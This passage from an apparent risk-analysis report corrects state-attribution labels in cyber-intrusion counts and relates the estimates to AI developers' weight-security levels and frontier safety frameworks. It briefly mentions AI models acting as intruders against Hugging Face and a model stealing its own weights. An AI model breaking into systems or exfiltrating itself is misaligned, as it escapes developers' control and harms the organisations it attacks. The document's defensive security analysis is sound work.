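| Midpoints of Olney's ranges | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 35 |
| Main example, adjusted as in Mandel and Barnes | 0.997 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.005 | 36 |
| Fewer missed state intrusions | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 34 |
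| More missed state intrusions | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 51.5 |

The weight for "criminal" matters most because it applies to 160 intrusions. Raising it by 0.01 adds 1.6 to the total, slightly more than raising the weight for moderate confidence by 0.10. It also has the least evidence behind it, since analysts rarely say how confident they are that an intrusion was ordinary crime. The adjustment from Mandel and Barnes lowers the total because so many intrusions are labeled "criminal". It raises the contribution of the "state" labels by about 4 but reduces that of the "criminal" labels by about 12.

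By contrast, reading high confidence as complete certainty rather than 93% hardly changes the total. SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* reports that Rob Joyce, then the cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, said an attribution from the White House podium is "100 percent". If all 15 high-confidence labels were that certain, the total would rise by only one.

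For a single total, the individual confidence levels matter only through their average. The 40 "state" labels have an average weight of about 0.77, and using 0.77 for each would give almost the same answer. The levels are useful when their mix changes. If analysts had high confidence in most of their attributions one year and low confidence in most the next, the number of "state" labels could stay at 40 while the expected number of state intrusions fell.

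### Correcting the same error twice

The weights already allow for mistakes in the labels, so they imply a sensitivity and a specificity. Of the 43.5 expected state intrusions, 30.7 are labeled "state", so the sensitivity is 30.7/43.5, or about 0.71. Of the 156.5 expected non-state intrusions, 147.2 are labeled "criminal", so the specificity is 147.2/156.5, or about 0.94.

With these two rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula turns the 40 labels into 43.5, the same number as the sum of the weights. Applying the formula to the 43.5 would give about 49, and the extra five or so state intrusions would come entirely from correcting the same errors twice. A researcher should therefore either correct the count of labels or add up the weights, but not both. If the weights turn out to be miscalibrated, the solution is to change them. Either method still needs a separate correction for undetected intrusions.

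The implied rates are also a useful check on the mapping. The main example is within both ranges suggested earlier, 0.60 to 0.90 for sensitivity and 0.90 to 0.99 for specificity. With the same weights for the "state" labels, a sensitivity in the suggested range requires a weight for "criminal" between about 0.02 and 0.13, which is where the last two rows of the table come from. A weight of 0.20 would mean that analysts missed more than half of all state intrusions, even though it might look harmless for a single case.

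### What the analyst believed beforehand

A weight combines the evidence in a case with what the analyst believed before seeing it. The two are easier to separate using **odds**, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A weight of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the analyst started at even odds, the evidence must have multiplied the odds by 3. This multiplier is the **likelihood ratio**, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if a state was responsible than if it was not.

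Now suppose that states carry out only 15% of intrusions of this kind. The starting odds should have been 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.53, which is a probability of 0.35, so even with the same evidence, a state is still less likely than not to be the culprit.

In general, if the analyst started from a probability of π₀ and the appropriate starting point is π₁, then

New odds = [*w*/(1 − *w*)] × [(1 − π₀)/π₀] × [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

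An analyst who started at 15% and still reached 0.75 would have needed much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 17. That weight should stay at 0.75, because reducing it to 0.35 would count the low base rate twice. The correct adjustment therefore depends on the analyst's starting probability, which published attributions seldom include.

For the whole dataset, the analysts' starting probability can matter more than anything else. If all the weights in the main example came from analysts who started at even odds, changing the starting probability to 15% would reduce the total from 43.5 to about 20. But 20 out of 200 is 10%, which is lower than the 15% assumed. A researcher can put the 10% back into the formula and repeat until the share stops changing, at about 4%, or 8 state intrusions. If the analysts had instead started at 22%, the same process would leave the total at 43.5.

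The average weight suggests which starting point is right. Evidence raises the probability in some cases and lowers it in others, so calibrated analysts who start every case from the same probability will finish with an average close to it. The average weight in the main example is 0.22. Analysts who started every case at even odds would have to be badly miscalibrated to finish with that average, so a starting point near 22% is much more plausible.

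Removing the prior matters more when the weights come from somewhere else. A firm that mostly investigates attacks on foreign ministries might reasonably start from a 60% probability that a state was responsible. Its analysts could then start from the same figure when investigating an attack on a software company, where a much lower one would be appropriate. The best solution would be for analysts to record their starting probability or to give the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a state had done it than if it hadn't.

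### When several cases share the same evidence

Adding up the weights gives the right expected number of state intrusions even if the cases are related, but the uncertainty around that number depends heavily on how they are related. If the cases are independent, the variance is the sum of *w*(1 − *w*). In the main example, the variance is about 18 and the standard deviation is 4.2, so a 95% interval would run from about 35 to 52 state intrusions.

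Intrusions in the same threat cluster share evidence and usually a culprit, so the variance includes an extra term for each pair of related cases:

Variance = sum of *w*(1 − *w*) + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs

Suppose that the 200 intrusions came from 40 clusters of five, and that all five intrusions in each cluster had the same weight and culprit. The variance would be five times as large, and the interval would run from about 25 to 62. If the correlation within each cluster were 0.5 instead, the interval would run from about 29 to 58.

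A mistake in the mapping also affects many cases at once. If the right weight for "criminal" were 0.12 instead of 0.08, all 160 weights would be too low by 0.04, and the total would be too low by 6.4. Collecting data on more intrusions would increase the absolute error without making it easier to notice.

Shared evidence can also mislead a researcher who combines several reports about one intrusion. If two firms start at even odds and each reach 0.75 from separate evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 0.90. If the second firm only repeats the first one's findings, the probability should stay at 0.75. Later reports may also state as fact what the first report called probable. Dhami (2018) warns that when agencies rely on earlier reports, miscommunicated uncertainty can lead to compound errors.

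### Why many analysts dislike numbers

Many analysts object that a number suggests more precision than the evidence supports. At the Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, staff initially resisted numbers, especially percentages, because readers might mistake them for scientific calculations. According to Barnes, as cited by Wintle and colleagues, the staff got used to numbers over time, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgements analysts were making.

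The objection that numbers imply too much precision is fair when someone reports that states carried out exactly 43.5 intrusions. Giving a range answers most of it, as Kent did by adding "give or take" to each number. Counting labels instead would not remove the imprecision, because it gives every "state" label a weight of 1 and every "criminal" label a weight of 0. Those weights assume that no label is mistaken, which is almost certainly wrong.

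Critics also argue that precise numbers could bias analysts or the people who rely on them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) noted in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers had rarely tested such claims. The survey of officials provides some related evidence, since the officials were overconfident whether they used numbers or words.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that the seven-step scale from Directive 203 has too many categories. The analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the scale, and proposes four steps instead, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The Canadian analysts used nine levels and distinguished likely from unlikely events very well, so finer scales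 can work, at least for forecasts. But four steps would be enough for a count of state intrusions, which depends mainly on the average weight, and would provide more information than a finer scale that analysts don't use.

Kent called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. He conceded that they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Results from Wintle and colleagues suggest that this is less of a problem when the number appears next to the word. Most participants in Irwin and Mandel's experiments also considered numbers more informative, although the analysts were about equally split on which format they preferred.

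Numbers would also help the agencies, because without a record of stated probabilities an agency cannot find out whether its analysts' "moderate confidence" judgments are right 60% or 90% of the time. For attribution, it would also need to learn the truth in a reasonable sample of cases, which is harder. The Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to the CIA, but later ended the experiment.

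Sometimes analysts have no basis for any number. Kent reserved the word "possible" for such cases and wanted analysts to use it without giving odds. It is more honest to handle these intrusions with worst-case bounds than to give each a weight of 0.5, which sounds neutral. For the 100 unattributed intrusions in the earlier example, that weight would add 50 state intrusions, more than the 43.5 from all 200 labelled ones.

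## Which compromise probabilities do AI developers plan with?

AI developers usually state their public goals for protecting their models as a kind of attacker to stop or a level of security to reach, not as a probability of a break-in. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's 2024 scale, which has five tiers of attacker **operational capacity** (OC1 to OC5) and five **security levels** (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is designed to stop attackers in the tier with the same number.

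### RAND's tiers and levels

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, summarised the tiers by the resources available to a single operation.

| Tier | Typical attackers | Budget up to | Team and time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Several days | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers, or capable groups in low-priority attacks | $10,000 | Several weeks | SL2 |
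| OC3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | $1 million | About 10 people, several months | SL3 |
| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in standard operations | $10 million | About 100 people, a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | $1 billion | About 1,000 people, several years | SL5 |

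Criminal syndicates, insiders and industrial spies are in OC3, and standard state operations are in OC4. The labels on past intrusions can therefore affect which security level a developer aims for. If only criminals have broken into similar companies, SL3 may look sufficient, but if some of the intruders were governments, there is a case for SL4. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it.

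A "state" label does not show that an intrusion belongs in OC4, however, because RAND defines the tiers by the resources behind an operation and names attackers only as examples. The email break-ins that i-Soon allegedly carried out at Chinese ministries' request were state intrusions, but at no more than about $75,000 per inbox, they were probably far smaller than $10 million operations. Suppose all 40 of the hypothetical intrusions labelled "state" were labelled correctly, but only 10 had OC4 resources or better. A developer who counted all 40 as OC4 would overestimate the number of such intrusions by a factor of four. Assigning the tiers would take another judgement, with its own error rates.

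RAND uses words of likelihood to define the levels themselves. It defines SL4 as a system that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". On the scale that US intelligence agencies use, "likely" would mean 55% to 80%, but RAND was not writing under their rules, and "most" does not specify how many operations would still succeed. RAND defines SL5 more tentatively, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about both levels. Some thought that the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

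### What the capability scores measure

RAND also scored 38 methods of attack, such as bribing an employee or exploiting an unpatched flaw, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each tier. Each score measures only how feasible one method is for one tier, not the probability that an AI company will lose its weights.

Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed at one step. The victim is an average technology company whose only defences are those of SL1 and the specific defence the method is designed to defeat. The step counts as a success if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. The score is for the actor in the tier that is best at that method, and it does not account for how many operations take place.

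The chance of a complete theft could therefore be much lower or higher than the chance of success at any one step. Suppose a theft requires three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The theft would then succeed 51% of the time. If the attacker can also try a second, independent route with the same odds, the chance that at least one route works is 76%. Defences better than SL1 would lower all these probabilities by an unknown amount.

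The scores are expert judgements, not frequencies. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. It summarised their views as a conceptual "center of mass" because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3, so the scores are least certain for states.

Past incidents influenced the scores, and mistaken attributions could have too. RAND disregarded an expert's claim that a method was infeasible for a tier if several actors in that tier had already used it. Applying this rule requires knowing who the actors were. If investigators had never corrected the initial attribution in the JPMorgan case, the break-in would have looked like evidence of what governments can do, rather than what criminals can do.

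Such a mistake could also put a defence at the wrong level. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching tier scored above 1 for the method it stops. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so companies that want protection only from criminals and insiders don't need defences against those eight. If a criminal group had used one of these methods and investigators had blamed a state, SL3 would lack a defence that it needs. Mistaking a state for criminals could make SL3 stricter than necessary.

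### Forecasts and targets with numbers

Dean's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027, gives RAND's levels an explicit probability. To reach a given level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching tier of attackers to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months. The 95% is a requirement, not an estimate of any company's security. Dean thought OpenAI and Anthropic met only the second level in December 2024, mainly because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights.

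The 95% is the chance of stopping an attempt once it is made, and doesn't account for how often attempts happen. It also applies to one tier at a time, so a company could have a 95% chance of stopping a criminal syndicate and a much lower chance of stopping an intelligence agency. The two months probably cover only removing the data, since Dean describes OC4 operations as lasting a year.

In an online discussion of RAND's levels, one participant defined weights as "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal them within two years. "Top-priority" meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an effort for that long.

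Dean's 95% covers a much shorter period than the 80% to 90%, so it may not be the stricter target. If an attacker made an independent attempt every two months, a company that stopped each one with 95% probability would have only a 54% chance of stopping all 12 over two years. To raise that chance to 80% to 90%, it would have to stop each attempt with about 98% to 99% probability. Real attempts would not be independent, because a barrier that stops an attacker once may do so again and because attackers learn from failure, but the calculation still shows how much the time period matters.

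Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops on AI security. One question was whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Dean reports "strong consensus" and takes it as a sign that security was far from adequate against states, which implies that most respondents expected a theft.

The poll combines whether states will try, how often they will try, and whether they will succeed, which Dean's 95% treats separately. A high probability of theft by 2030 is therefore compatible with a low success rate per attempt. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 30 independent attempts would have a 79% chance of producing at least one theft. The poll also covers every leading US developer, so the chance that a particular company loses a model could be much lower. People who attend AI security workshops may be unusually worried about theft, and the respondents answered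 no later than April 2025, before attackers had the AI tools of late 2026.

### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for the highest level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

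The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, and who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The main proposed defence is a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in separate enclaves inside this network, and physical limits on how fast data can leave would prevent theft even if other defences failed.

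The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". The draft is less confident and describes the expected result only as a system that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. A developer who read only the first description might assign SL5 a much higher probability of success than the second supports.

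Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links between data centres from a state. A "no" to either question could greatly change the chance of stopping an OC5 operation.

Work on the lower levels is also under way. The agenda of a data-centre security workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026).

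### Which attackers do the developers name?

The strongest commitments to resist state attackers depend on what other companies do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could substantially help with severe cyberattacks, biological and other weapons attacks, or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". Earlier versions recommended only SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI, a research organisation.

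Google DeepMind explains why it stops there. It concedes that a model capable of greatly assisting cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm from a theft. It also thinks higher security would harm innovation too much. For weapons, it argues that the actors who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it at the level of OC3. This argument is weaker if a more capable thief might leak the weights or sell them to those actors.

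Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It reserves SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers at similar cost, and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. It may also accept less than the recommended level if its security is as good as that of similar models elsewhere, in which case the standard depends on competitors' defences rather than on the attacker.

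Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. If a model could replace scarce experts in developing novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". It makes the same recommendation for AI that can automate AI research, and wants developers to stop attackers including "those backed by top-tier states". But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to its recommendations. For the weapons risk, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers", but doesn't promise a specific level of security.

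In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard so that it covered neither sophisticated insiders nor anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Under the 2025 wording, the standard covered a theft by an unsophisticated employee only if no government had recruited that employee, which is a question of attribution.

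OpenAI is less clear about which attackers it has in mind. In the security section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises to protect model weights and other assets "from unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". The section lists measures against insiders, such as screening and monitoring staff, but does not mention criminals or states. OpenAI also uses the framework as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. There it promises "adequate cybersecurity protection" without specifying against whom, so outsiders can't use the summary to judge whether OpenAI is aiming for something like SL3 or SL4.

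OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers its most serious risks, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for a model's capabilities. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High capability triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. The gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

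| Source | Situation | Security level | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Model could help people cause severe harm | SL2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors |
| Google DeepMind | Model can fully automate AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Any "threat actors", or AI systems |
| Anthropic, for the industry | Model can automate AI research | Roughly SL4 | Top-tier states and insiders with full access |
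| OpenAI | Frontier models in general | No RAND level | Insiders |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Company is close to fully automating AI research | SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend SL4 for fully automated AI research, while Thiergart and colleagues consider such research the main reason to build SL5. In RAND's terms, SL4 defends against a state's standard operations, but states might make a model capable of this research one of their top priorities. Incident counts can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet seen how states would treat such a target.

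RAND's tiers also have no obvious place for an AI model that is itself the intruder, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Google DeepMind uses the scale for lack of a better one, but notes that RAND did not design it for a model that steals its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider and leave specific defences to later drafts.

### Which of these numbers can incident counts correct?

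Dean's 95% and the forum's 80% to 90% are targets, so better data could show whether a company meets them, but not that the targets are wrong. The workshop poll and RAND's scores are expert judgements. Incidents influenced the scores, and perhaps the poll, but no formula connects either one to a count of incidents, so the Rogan-Gladen correction can't be applied to them.

Dean does base one input on history, the assumption that 0.5% of employees with access to a leading US company's secrets are leaking them to an adversary. This is roughly the rate of known spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff. It can be corrected in the same way as a count of intrusions. If investigators had found only half of the project's spies, the true rate would be 1%. The chance of at least one spy among 200 employees would then rise from 63% to 87%, assuming each employee's loyalty is independent.

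RAND also cites leaked documents showing that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. This count needs no correction for attribution, because the agencies knew which operations were their own. But it is 15 years old and covers all kinds of targets, and American AI developers have less reason to fear US agencies than those of rival countries.

A corrected count could still improve the expert judgements, as long as experts answer narrower questions than whether a state will steal a model by 2030. A survey could start with the corrected rate of state intrusions at technology firms, which is between 0.05 and 0.13 per firm-year in the hypothetical dataset under the suggested ranges for sensitivity and specificity. Experts could then estimate how much more often states break into a leading AI developer, and how often such a break-in would reach the weights. The survey should include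 a note that the rate already allows for wrong labels.

The count would be less useful for checking Dean's 95%, which requires knowing how many attempts fail. Confirmed intrusions include only attackers who got in. A company would need records of the attempts it blocked, and identifying who was behind those is probably even harder. Red-team tests could supply some of the missing data on failed attempts.

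Incident counts are even less useful for estimating the probability of the last step, from a break-in to the loss of the weights. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. With so few cases, changing the attribution of a single leak could raise the number of state thefts from zero to one. For now, any estimate has to come mainly from expert judgement.

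## How far do labelling errors move the estimated risk to an AI developer?

A developer planning its defences needs the probability of a break-in over the next year or the next five years, not a rate per firm-year. The Poisson model converts one into the other. It assumes that intrusions happen independently and at a constant average rate, in which case the chance of getting through *t* years without one is exp(−rate × *t*). The chance of at least one intrusion is therefore

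Probability = 1 − exp(−rate × *t*)

The labels in the hypothetical dataset give a rate of 0.08 state intrusions per firm-year, or a 7.7% chance of at least one in any given year. The table applies the same formula to three of the corrected shares calculated earlier. All the figures are illustrative and describe an average firm in the dataset.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | State share | Rate per firm-year | One year | Five years |
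|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 6.4% | 28% |
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | 0.200 | 0.080 | 7.7% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.231 | 0.092 | 8.8% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 13.9% | 53% |

When the rate is low, the annual probability is close to the rate, so an error in the state share changes both in nearly the same proportion. The five-year probability changes proportionally less, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

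The five-year figures also depend more than the annual ones on the assumption that every firm faces the same rate. If half the firms had a rate of 0.16 and states never attacked the other half, the average rate would still be 0.08. The average annual risk would be 7.4%, close to the 7.7% in the table, but the five-year risk would be 28% instead of 33%.

Relabelling intrusions cannot change their total rate, which is 200 in 500 firm-years, or 0.40 per firm per year. An average firm has a 33% chance of at least one intrusion in a year and an 86% chance in five years, whoever is responsible.

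### When does the label matter?

A developer can ignore the labels if it cares only about whether any attacker gets in and its defences work equally well against all attackers. If it adds controls that stop 78% of otherwise successful intrusions, the total rate falls from 0.40 to 0.088 and the annual risk falls to 8.4%, regardless of the share of intrusions that states carry out.

Now suppose the controls stop 90% of criminal intrusions but only 30% of state ones. The remaining rate is

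0.40 × [0.70 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π)]

and the state share π now affects the total risk.

| State share | Residual annual risk, 90% and 30% stopped | Residual annual risk, 78% of both stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.231 | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| 0.375 | 12.2% | 8.4% |

With a state share of 0.20, the unequal controls would also leave a risk of 8.4%, but states would account for 64% of the intrusions that still succeeded. The percentages of intrusions stopped must describe the effect of new controls, because all 200 intrusions in the dataset got past the firms' existing defences.

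The unequal case is probably closer to the leading AI developers' situation. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's third security level. That level is meant to stop criminal syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report describes state attackers who chain together previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

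### Testing a range of error rates

Since nobody has measured the sensitivity and specificity of the "state" label, a developer needs to know how much the estimated risk changes across plausible values of both. Epidemiologists call this kind of calculation **quantitative bias analysis**. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, consider it essential when a report recommends an action and reasonable assumptions about bias could change the decision.

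Lash and colleagues give the example of power lines and childhood leukaemia. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had found an association with strong electromagnetic fields at home, with relative risks of around 1.7. Conventional analyses put the relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving the power lines. A bias analysis then gave much wider intervals, which included both no effect and effects too large to be consistent with surveillance data. Lash and colleagues conclude that policymakers should have given the original evidence less weight.

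The simplest method is one-way analysis, which changes one input and holds the others fixed. With specificity at 0.95, raising sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers the estimated annual risk of a state intrusion from 10.3% to 6.8%. With sensitivity at 0.80, raising specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the estimate from 5.6% to 9.2%.

A researcher can calculate a grid of combinations to see what happens when both rates are wrong at once, which one-way analysis cannot show. Each cell below gives the corrected rate of state intrusions per firm-year, with the annual probability in brackets.

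| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.080 (7.7%) | 0.109 (10.3%) | 0.119 (11.2%) | 0.129 (12.1%) |
| 0.70 | 0.067 (6.4%) | 0.092 (8.8%) | 0.101 (9.7%) | 0.110 (10.4%) |
| 0.80 | 0.057 (5.6%) | 0.080 (7.7%) | 0.088 (8.5%) | 0.096 (9.2%) |
| 0.90 | 0.050 (4.9%) | 0.071 (6.8%) | 0.078 (7.5%) | 0.085 (8.2%) |

The estimated rate ranges from 0.050 to 0.129, a factor of 2.6. The lowest estimate is in the bottom left corner, and analysts who readily blame governments would be near it, with few misses and many false alarms. The highest is in the top right, and very cautious analysts would be near that one. The estimate hardly changes between the other two corners (0.080 and 0.085), where both error rates are at their worst or both at their best. A developer could therefore learn more from knowing how readily a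 firm's analysts blame governments than from knowing how skilled they are.

A grid gives every combination of error rates equal weight, although some are more plausible than others. **Monte Carlo simulation** accounts for this by drawing the error rates from probability distributions. Lash (2007) used it in *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* to reanalyse studies of pesticides and cancer without access to the individual records. The same approach would work for a researcher who has only a security firm's published totals.

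For the hypothetical dataset, each round of the simulation has three steps:

1. Draw a sensitivity and a specificity from the beta distributions introduced earlier, Beta(20, 5) and Beta(76, 4).
2. Put them into the Rogan-Gladen formula with the apparent share of 0.20.
3. Multiply the corrected share by 0.40 and convert the resulting rate into an annual probability.

For example, a draw of 0.74 and 0.96 gives a share of 0.229, a rate of 0.091 and an annual risk of 8.7%. Over many thousands of rounds, the median risk is about 7.7%, and 95% of the results fall between about 5.1% and 10.4%. Also allowing for chance variation in the 200 labels widens the interval to roughly 4.3% to 11.7%, which matches the Bayesian interval calculated earlier for the state share. Lash and colleagues note that simulation generally approximates a Bayesian analysis well if the distributions don't conflict with the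 data.

Some draws can produce impossible results, such as a negative number of state intrusions. With these distributions that happens only about once in 30,000 rounds, when the false alarm rate exceeds 20%. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes in brain scans, shows how to report such cases. The study ran a grid and then 50,000 random draws, and discarded the impossible results. It reported the proportion kept, because a low proportion would cast doubt on the assumed error rates.

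The choice of distribution also affects the result. A uniform distribution from 0.60 to 0.90 would make a sensitivity of 0.599 impossible and one of 0.601 as likely as 0.80, which is why Lash and colleagues call uniform distributions exceptionally unrealistic. They also warn against assuming that related error rates are independent. Analysts who catch more state intrusions may also tend to raise more false alarms, and a correlation of −0.5 between sensitivity and specificity would make the simulated interval about a fifth wider.

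When there is no validation study, the distributions have to come from experts. Lash and colleagues describe an expert who thinks a false alarm rate is probably between 5% and 20%. If the expert's uncertainty is symmetrical on the log-odds scale, the median is about 10%, below the midpoint of 12.5%. They recommend checking such opinions against the literature, since experts are often overconfident and may overrate studies that agree with them.

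### How do labelling errors compare with the other unknowns?

A developer worried about its model weights has to estimate more than the rate at which states break into technology firms. It also has to allow for intrusions that nobody detects, for the difference between itself and the firms in the dataset, and for the chance that a break-in leads to the loss of the weights. One way to combine these is

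Rate of theft = (0.40 × π / *d*) × *m* × *q*

where *d* is the proportion of state intrusions that firms detect, *m* is how many times as often states break into an AI developer as into an average firm in the dataset, and *q* is the chance that a break-in leads to theft of the weights. As before, a researcher has to correct the labels before dividing by the detection rate. This follows a general rule from Lash and colleagues, to undo errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose.

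The choice of reference firms can greatly change the estimated risk. In the earlier two-group example, analysts labelled 50 intrusions at AI developers, of which states had carried out about 21, and 150 at other technology firms, of which states had carried out about 23. Suppose 12 of the 100 firms were AI developers. They would have contributed 60 firm-years, so their rate of state intrusions would be 0.36 per firm-year, compared with 0.05 at the other firms and 0.09 overall. The annual risk would be 30% for an AI developer and 5% for another firm. An AI developer that used the overall rate would estimate its risk at 9%.

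The chance that a break-in leads to theft is harder to estimate. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 did not reach the systems that housed its models. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 (CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026)). They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on system and reached internal systems in under 72 hours, according to Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. That access is an important step, but an intruder would still have to find the weights and copy terabytes of data without being stopped.

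If theft requires three further independent steps, each with a 40% chance of success, *q* is 0.064. It is 0.008 if each step has a 20% chance and 0.512 if each has an 80% chance. The next table starts from a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95, a detection rate of 0.40, an AI developer that states break into twice as often as the average firm, and a *q* of 0.064. These values give a 2.5% annual risk that a state steals the weights. Each row changes one of these inputs.

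| Input | Range | Annual risk of theft by a state | Factor by which the rate varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.60 to 0.90 | 3.4% to 2.2% | 1.5 |
| Specificity | 0.90 to 0.99 | 1.8% to 3.0% | 1.7 |
| Detection rate for state intrusions | 0.20 to 0.80 | 5.0% to 1.3% | 4 |
| State intrusions relative to the average firm | 1 to 4 times | 1.3% to 5.0% | 4 |
| Chance that a break-in leads to theft | 0.008 to 0.512 | 0.3% to 18.5% | 64 |

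Analysts often plot such results in a **tornado diagram**, a chart of horizontal bars with the widest at the top. Here, the bar for theft would be by far the widest, and the two bars for labelling errors would be at the bottom.

Varying all the inputs at once in a simulation leads to the same conclusion. The last three inputs have lognormal distributions with the ranges above as their 95% intervals, and sensitivity and specificity have the same beta distributions as before. Excluding the roughly 1% of draws in which a probability exceeds 1, the annual risk of theft ranges from about 0.25% to 22%. If the true state share were known to be exactly 0.20, the range would still be about 0.26% to 21%.

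The ranking depends on the ranges, which are invented. Labelling errors would matter much more if specificity could be as low as 0.83, because the corrected rate would then fall to about a quarter of the labelled rate. They also matter more when a developer compares two years than when it estimates an absolute risk. Detection, the choice of firms and the chance of theft cancel out of the comparison if they stay the same, but a change in the analysts' accuracy does not.

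A developer should correct for every error that might be large, whichever way it moves the estimate. A security team that wants a bigger budget could correct for missed and undetected state intrusions but not for false alarms. Each correction might be sound, but the resulting estimate would be too high. Lash and colleagues warn that choosing biases by their expected direction leads to biased conclusions.

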